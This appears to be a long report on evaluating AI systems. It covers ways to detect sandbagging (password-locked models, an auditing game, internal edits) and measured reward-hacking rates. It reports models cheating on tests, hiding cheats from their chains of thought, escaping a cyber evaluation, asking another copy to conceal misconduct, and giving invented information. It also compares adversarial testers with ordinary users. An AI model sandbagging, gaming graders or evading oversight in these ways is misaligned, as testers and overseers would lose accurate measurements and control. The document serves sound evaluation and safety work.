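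These signs aren't dependable. On tasks where the model had to call a software tool, there were no answer letters to favour, and the altered Qwen's errors closely resembled the smaller model's. Someone who knows that testers count letters can also correct for the bias. At one setting, this correction cut the share of D answers from 70% to 13%, but it also raised accuracy from 53% to 73%, undoing about half of the sandbagging.

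### Building a model with a hidden ability

Researchers usually test sandbagging detection methods on password-locked models, which teams can also use to check their elicitation. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) trained a model on 240 science questions, each paired with the right answer when the password was included and a wrong answer when it was not. After training, the gap between the model's scores with and without the password showed how much ability it was hiding.

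Testers who don't have the password can look for the hidden ability in several ways:

- They can try different prompts, or put worked examples in the prompt, and look for an unusually large gain.
- They can add random noise to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it may disrupt the habit of underperforming before it damages the skill.
- They can use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity inside the model. They train it on recordings of the model pretending to be honest and dishonest, then check which of the two the activity during the test resembles.
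- They can fine-tune the model on correct answers, as they would in ordinary elicitation, and see whether its score jumps.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, AISI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest between people hiding sandbagging and people looking for it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The red team could give honest models odd habits to attract suspicion. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

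The percentages in the table are the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated Llama 3.1 8B on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes changed language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
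| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the blue team was at least 90% confident that a sandbagger was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was. The team got one of the five right in the first phase and two in the second. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak wasn't hiding anything. The rules probably also led the team to exaggerate its confidence.

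Reading transcripts did not reveal that Cedar was sandbagging because it imitated a weaker model's natural mistakes. Cedar counted 8 musical instruments in a list that included 11, while the small model it imitated counted 6, and Cedar's reasoning looked just as sincere as the small model's. The team made the opposite mistake with Yew, which differed from the trusted model only in size. They were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging because they had expected a bigger model to do better and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

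Prompting misled the team most. They tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including some that shouldn't have helped an honest model, such as Bible verses. Honest models often gained as much as sandbaggers, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Probes did better, giving high deception scores for Cedar on many tasks. But they also gave high scores in response to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The researchers tried adding noise only after the game, when they knew the answers. It raised scores by up to about 9% on average where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't, a difference too small and irregular to identify a sandbagger.

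Fine-tuning worked best. When it had time, the team trained a model on many repetitions of a single correct solution written by a Claude model. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. Training on a different kind of task also improved Cedar but not Oak, which held back only on hacking tasks. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking task, but the researchers did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

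But Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of that gain wasn't hidden ability. Baobab, an honest model, also gained 10 points on a set of science questions after training on one example. A tester who called every large gain sandbagging would accuse honest models. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can establish whether there was any.

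Two sandbagging models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method works. The red team also trained Cedar and Oak directly to sandbag, so neither had to reason about when to fail. A model that did reason about this might leave evidence in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. It might also be harder to fix, for instance if it performed well only when it recognised that it was being trained.

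### Editing the model's internal state

Two later papers tried to restore hidden abilities by changing what happens inside a model as it answers. In August 2026, Tan and colleagues reported that sandbagging in three small models often depended on one direction in the model's internal state. Early layers set a value along that direction, and a later layer used it in settling on an answer. The researchers replaced this value, at a single layer, with its average from runs in which the model answered honestly. They measured the effect as

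R = (edited score − sandbagged score)/(honest score − sandbagged score)

If a model scores 20% when sandbagging, 90% when honest and 83% after the edit, R is 0.9. The edit worked in 28 of 33 cases, with a median R of 0.96 over all 33. Later layers could restore the sandbagging value if the researchers made the edit too early, and the answer was already fixed if they made it too late.

The edit failed on all 15 models that had undergone a further step called circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal state across many layers whenever the password is missing. To unlock these models, the researchers stored the password's internal traces and inserted them into runs without it. This restored full performance, and traces from a wrong password of the same form worked equally well. Both methods need an example of the model in its honest condition, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model would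 have to find first.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The researchers recorded which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it followed instructions to underperform, or sandbag. In all four models tested, groups of heads that normally worked together became less closely linked during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered some of the lost score, and adjusting those heads with a little training recovered more.

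The comparison with other methods shows that results depend heavily on the kind of sandbagging. The table gives accuracy after each method. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B were told to underperform, and scored 27% and 17% before any method was applied. The two Mistral models were trained to underperform and took a different test, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Method | Qwen3, instructed | Llama 3.3, instructed | Mistral, password-locked | Mistral, circuit-broken |
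|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the opening words of the answer | 68% | 28% | 57% | 61% |
| Put five worked examples in the prompt | 73% | 20% | 58% | 27% |
| Add noise | 56% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Fine-tune a small add-on to the model | 57% | 74% | 39% | 55% |
| Adjust the selected heads | 70% | 77% | 52% | 57% |

On the password-locked Mistral, putting five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, the reverse of what happened with Cedar. The two studies used different models, locks and training settings, so neither result shows which method is better in general. Testers who suspect sandbagging should try several methods and treat the highest score as the best estimate of ability.

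All of this evidence about sandbagging is artificial, because researchers told or trained the models to underperform. Even for the commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores dropped to 1.2% only when researchers asked them to underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models underperformed without an explicit instruction, though in situations that researchers had designed. None of these experiments shows a released model holding back of its own accord on an ordinary capability test, but they do show that a careful team could miss it if one did.

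### Three time horizons for one model

The evidence of cheating is more direct, since testers have caught it in commercial models that nobody had told to cheat. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

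The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A simple example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts at 16-hour tasks, and it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in six. Its success rate is 25% if the tester counts the cheats as failures, 50% if the tester excludes them and 75% if the tester counts them as successes. Because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate changes the horizon a lot. With a slope of 0.6, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, those three rates on their own would imply horizons of about 2.6, 16 and 100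 hours.

Each rule has a weakness. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the agent as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining runs are typical, but Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that were most useful to METR for estimating the agent's limit, and some of these had no honest runs left.

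The choice also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, but at 270 hours it would have been far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures a sound measurement. It judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

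### How often models cheat

AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, in which a model must find a secret string inside a simulated computer system. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. AISI found that models didn't reliably report cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their chains of thought. When asked afterwards about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

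Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker includes a 25-scenario test of reward hacking. According to UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

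Differences this large could reverse a ranking on any benchmark with a weak grader. If one agent solves 60% of the tasks and never cheats, while another solves 40% and passes half of the rest by cheating, the second scores higher, 70% to 60%.

The exact rates are less certain to carry over to other work. One run of each of the 25 scenarios could only produce multiples of 4%, so a figure such as 0.8% implies repeated runs, which don't add new ways to cheat. AISI's results also show that models from the two best-placed companies will cheat in some settings. Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are different models that faced different tests, so the contrast between METR's finding and Gray Swan's doesn't prove that OpenAI has solved the problem.

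The wording of a task can also change the rate, as METR noted in its work on Sol, but telling a system to play fair may not stop it from cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists cheating rates for several prompts, including 80% for the original and 95% for one that asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. That increase may be due to chance.

### Models that recognise a test

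Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous skill, which lowers its capability score. It could also look for the grader and try to satisfy it instead of doing the task, which raises the score. And a model that would cheat in ordinary work could behave well during a test of honesty. Recognising a test isn't misconduct, since people sitting an exam also know they are being tested, but the tester needs to know whether it changes the result.

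Some evidence from 2026 supports each side. METR saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis of the July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the analysis, the models broke their constraints in pursuit of a higher score, which they could do only if they had worked out that there was a score.

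The same researchers trained small models by rewarding wrong answers whenever the prompt announced a test. The models also sandbagged when the announcement used new wording. A habit of failing tests can therefore spread beyond the prompts used in training, though the researchers had to create the habit first.

Telling models without such training that they were being tested had little effect. In one condition, Cacioli told the three small models that they were taking a high-stakes test under close scrutiny, but didn't ask them to underperform. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points in any subject. These models answered with a single letter and had no room to reason, so the result is a poor guide to how a large agent would behave when it works for hours and can inspect its surroundings.

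METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's 0.8% rate is good news if GPT-6.2 Astra behaves the same way when nobody seems to be testing it, but the rate alone can't show whether it does.

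### What testers can do

Testers looking for sandbagging or faults in the harness mostly read failed runs. Cheating shows up in the successful runs, so testers have to read those too, starting with the longest tasks and any that an agent finished surprisingly fast. They should check which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, because its summary may leave out the shortcut. On tests with many thousands of runs, another model can read the runs first, and people can check a sample of those it passes and those it flags.

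Both systems in a comparison need equally thorough checks. Suppose two agents each cheat successfully on 20 of 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 18 of one agent's cheats and 12 of the other's. If caught cheats count as failures, the agent that hides its cheating better gains six points over the other.

The plan that testers register before the first scored run should also define cheating and how it will be scored. Otherwise a developer could choose whichever of three horizons looked best. Counting cheats as failures is a sensible main rule for a buyer, who wants the work done properly. The tester can publish the other two results beside it, as METR did. A large spread among the three means the score is unreliable. When testers discover a loophole, the best remedy is to close it and rerun the task on every system, including those that didn't exploit it.

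A test for dangerous capabilities also needs a record of how the agent cheated. An agent that breaks into the grading program hasn't solved the assigned problem, but it has shown some skill at breaking into programs. Recording the run only as a failure would discard that evidence.

To see whether an agent's awareness of being tested affects its score, testers can run the same tasks with and without signs of a test. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks in both forms. It solves 40 of them only when the prompt looks like ordinary work, and another 10 only when the prompt announces an evaluation. If the announcement made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 40,000 experiments. The tester would still have to read the runs to learn whether the agent held back or the extra text merely distracted it. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent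 may have recognised both versions as tests.

Records of real use avoid that problem. If an agent fixes 45% of bugs in a test and 70% in a company's daily work, it may be sandbagging, or the company's bugs may be easier. To find out which, the tester can take bug reports that the agent has already handled at work and give them to a fresh copy in the test, with the code restored to its earlier state. A developer can make this comparison more easily than an outsider. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol and shared incidents it found with METR, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR warns that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether such monitoring still works as models improve, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

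## How adversarial testers differ from ordinary users

An agent can do much worse at work than in a test, even if it isn't holding back or cheating, because different people are giving it instructions. A tester may spend days looking for the prompt that gets the best result or the email that does the most damage, while a customer just types a request and reads the answer. Work psychologists have long studied a similar gap between what employees can do and what they usually do.

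### Typical and maximum performance

*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces the distinction to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who separated tests of people's best performance from tests of what they do day to day. For example, almost anyone can be courteous in a job interview, but an employer needs to know whether they will stay courteous on the job.

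In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this idea to supermarket cashiers, comparing each cashier's speed at processing items in a short test with the same cashier's speed over a longer period. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at work. Sackett and colleagues argued that motivation caused the difference. People try hard when they know they are being assessed, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time. Under those conditions, the remaining differences between people come mostly from ability, whereas on an ordinary shift they also come from how hard each person tries.

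In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two hardware retailers' websites. The task was so tedious that eight other volunteers quit. When the conditions called for maximum performance, the students tried harder, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how much effort each of them made.

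A later review, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), combined the available studies and estimated the correlation at 0.42. If both kinds of performance follow bell curves, then of two random workers, the one who did better in a test would also do better day to day about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation may be higher, because mismatched measures tend to lower a correlation, and Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies measured both kinds of performance in the same way.

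Like the cashiers' short test, most tests of AI systems measure performance at its best. The tester gives the model a clear, self-contained task, often at its highest effort setting and in a good harness. A language model doesn't get bored on a long shift, but its results can still be worse in ordinary use because the request is vague, the effort setting is the default, or the user gives up after one bad answer. Typical performance therefore depends on the user as well as the system. The system that wins the test may do worse than its rival when a company's staff use it, and the test alone can't show how likely that is.

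MiG-21 pilots often fell short of the aircraft's full potential, according to the National Archives. American crews still had good reason to prepare for the best a MiG could do, since their next opponent might be an expert. But an air force considering buying the aircraft would have needed to know what its own pilots could do with it.

### People who attack language models

Shortly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included researchers, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

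Many of the interviewees attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped to make the technology safer. One said that an ordinary user tries to get the model to do what the user wants, while an attacker wants something that the model's creators specifically don't want. The interviewees often described a model as a fortress, with walls to get around and back doors to find.

The testers used a lot of trial and error. One interviewee compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete", and others talked about spells and demons, because they couldn't explain why one wording worked and another didn't. They also posted screenshots of successful attacks, which others copied and changed. A few enthusiasts kept public collections of these attacks, which the models' developers also used to find and fix weaknesses.

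These habits produce a very different sample of inputs from ordinary use. The table gives the usual differences.

| | Adversarial tester | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the system do something its developer tried to prevent | Finish a task |
| Skill | Knows earlier attacks and can adapt them | Knows the problem, but may not know what to tell the system |
| Persistence | Studies each refusal and tries again | Rephrases once or twice, then gives up or accepts the answer |
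| Budget | Days of work, sometimes thousands of dollars | A few minutes and perhaps a subscription |
| Access | Often a programming interface, sometimes with filters turned off | The finished product with its filters on |
| Inputs | Unusual, and chosen because earlier ones nearly worked | Common, and often missing something important |

One person can belong to both groups. The adversarial testers Inie and colleagues interviewed also used language models to learn new subjects, play games and perfect a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. For these uses, they judged the model by whether it saved time or gave them something useful. Teams that work on elicitation fall between the two groups, since they have an attacker's patience and budget but, like ordinary users, usually want the task done well.

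The interviews are a better guide to enthusiasts than to criminals. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared their attacks openly, and acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The study also left out automated attacks. Since then, companies have hired professional attackers and competitions have offered large prizes, so money now motivates many people who once might have attacked these systems for fun.

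### Medical advice that didn't get through

Users can fail to benefit from an ability that a system has. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about someone who falls ill and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

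The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK what they would do in these scenarios and which conditions they suspected. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
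|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

The middle column shows that much of the drop in performance occurred because the models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. This was partly because people left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek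 emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answer in about half of the remaining cases, even though the model had suggested it. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

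The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation with users, though its lead there could be due to chance. Yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average. A buyer who chose a model by its score without users, or even by what it said in conversations, could have chosen the wrong one.

Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models pretending to be patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

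All three models came out in 2024, and Bean and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2025. A newer model may ask better questions and draw out the missing symptoms, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. The participants were also imagining an illness they had read about, whereas a real patient can feel the pain and has more reason to keep asking. The trial's more lasting result is that a model's score when working alone can't replace a test with users.

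Users with training can gain a great deal from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model were right, and none of the others were. But training does not always bring a large gain. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which practising doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

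### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers worry that language models could help people with little training to make biological weapons, partly because the models do well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

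Half of the participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to a group. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without help from staff, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

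The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

One fewer person finished in the second group than in the first. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models might have cut success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

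Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with access, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined all the tasks. They estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but doesn't rule out either no benefit or a large one.

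The participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed work with genetic sequences, and beginners couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Four in ten of those with models never showed the model a picture of their work. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so encouraging them to ask more questions might not have helped.

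Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners with no specialised tools or better harness. But the trial was easier than real-world work because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials. A developer can conclude that, by 2025, models with high scores on written tests had not made most beginners competent laboratory workers. The trial is much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a 2026 model.

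### What only real use reveals

So far the tests have made the systems look more useful or more dangerous than they were in ordinary use. Tests can also miss failures that ordinary users encounter, because there are so many users. A test of 2,000 conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs in one of every 50,000, but users having a million conversations a week will encounter it about 20 times each week.

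Users also produce failures that attackers have no reason to look for. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give harmful advice will write a cunning prompt, while an ordinary patient may forget to mention a stiff neck, or trust an answer because, as one participant in the Oxford study put it, "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that most adversarial testing concentrates on the model and neglects the people and organisations around it. They add that most testing is in English, and they call for monitoring after release because earlier testing cannot anticipate every problem. They draw on reasoning and experience from computer security rather than counts of failures, but the Oxford study fits their argument well.

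Long tasks in real settings can reveal abilities too. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which people closely study an agent's work on one or a few long, messy tasks, usually outside a sealed test environment. They argue that benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability, because the precise tasks that a program can grade are also the easiest for developers to train on. Benchmarks can also understate it, since an agent may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it or because the tester can't afford to spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks.

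Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such tests regularly. In the first, published in 2026, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks cover the programming, but the researchers were more interested in the rest of the job, which includes publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing a review by people the agent doesn't control.

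They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and gave it a computer and the necessary accounts. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50, and they did two practice runs that stopped before contacting Apple. They told the agent that it was taking part in an evaluation and could ask for help, but that they would count unnecessary requests against it.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. During that time, the harness woke the agent every five minutes to check for news, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being asked, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

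People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or faults in the set-up, such as a harness crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it already had. It made a second, more worrying error when it gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Nobody noticed until later. The researchers think the agent may have done this because it had detected that it was being tested. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

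One run can't show how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues say open-world evaluations aren't useful for ranking models, since luck could easily outweigh any difference between them. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test also didn't show whether the agent could have handled a rejection. But the run does show that the system can do the task with that much help. A spammer could build and submit a thousand apps at $25 each, for about $25,000 plus the cost of checking on them. The researchers therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

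In another experiment that combined daily use with an attack, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude agent run a small shop. In a later phase, the shop reported a profit every week, according to Kapoor and colleagues, but journalists from the Wall Street Journal still talked the agent into giving everything away. Both results are accurate, and the owner of a real shop would need to know both.

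### Whose results to use

The right testers depend on the decision.

| Decision | Whose results to use | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which system to buy for a team | The people who will use it, on their own work | Work they accept, and the time and money it took |
| Whether to offer advice to the public | A random sample of the public, with a control group | Whether people decide better with the system than without it |
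| Whether an agent may read outside emails or web pages | Skilled attackers who know how it works | The effort and money needed for the first success |
| Whether to restrict a dangerous ability | Experts with at least a real attacker's budget, and novices in a separate trial | What each group can achieve |
| Whether to prepare for an ability that may soon be cheap | Experts who run long, real tasks and give help where necessary | Whether it is possible, at what cost and with how much help |
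| Whether to keep a system on the market | Everyone who uses it, through monitoring and reports | Rare failures and unexpected uses |

Results from one group of users can mislead when they are applied to another. A hospital that relied on the models' 95% success rate at naming conditions would have expected far too much from a chatbot for patients. A regulator that relied on the laboratory trial alone could underestimate what a trained biologist could do. When a decision affects both novices and experts, as the release of a powerful general model does, the developer needs a separate result for each group, because an average of 5% for novices and 60% for experts, for example, would describe neither.

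### Do experts exaggerate everyday risk?

A developer whose product fails an expert attack may object, with some justification, that its customers will never meet such an attacker. Participants in Gray Swan's 2026 competition had more information than most real attackers. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. The biology trial also shows how far a beginner's results can fall short of what a model's test scores would lead one to expect.

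An expert's success rate measures how often an attack works when it is tried, but the rate at which customers come to harm also depends on how often they encounter attacks. Suppose an attack hidden in an email works on 5% of tries, and one in 100,000 emails contains such an attack. Against an agent that reads 100 emails a day, such attacks would succeed about once every 55 years. Its owner might reasonably accept that risk. Across a million such agents, though, there would be about 18,000 successful attacks a year. Attackers will also send more of these emails once they learn that the attacks are profitable.

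This example shows a weakness in the objection, because a hidden instruction can work even if the customer has no skill and no wish to attack. One expert can write it and send it to everybody, which exposes ordinary users to attacks they could never write themselves. The same is true of misuse, where the danger comes from the few most capable people with bad intentions. If only one user in 100,000 has both the skill and the intention, a product with 100 million users has a thousand such people.

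Skilled testers' methods also spread. Inie and colleagues found in interviews that people were copying and improving each other's attacks within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They also cite a study of 92 people in which participants without special training got past models' restrictions, though those who considered themselves knowledgeable did better. Someone can use a copied prompt without understanding why it works. A good harness can spread in the same way, because whoever downloads it benefits from much of its designer's skill.

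Some skills are harder to copy. Four hours of lessons in prompting and weeks of practice didn't make the laboratory novices expert users, and a prompt can't give someone steady hands for laboratory work. Developers also read public collections of attacks and block the ones they find, so an attack may stop working before many people have tried it. They can't block attacks on a model that people have already downloaded.

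Testers can measure how well a method transfers to novices by asking experts to write down what they did, giving the instructions to one group of novices, and comparing that group with another that has no instructions. Suppose the experts succeed on 60% of tasks and the unaided novices on 5%. If the instructions raise the novices to 50%, the experts' result is a fair forecast of what ordinary people could do once someone publishes the method. If the novices reach only 8%, most of the gap is due to skill, and the experts' result applies to a much smaller group of people. Both groups of novices would need the same model, tools and budget as the experts, because otherwise a difference in resources could be mistaken for a difference in skill.
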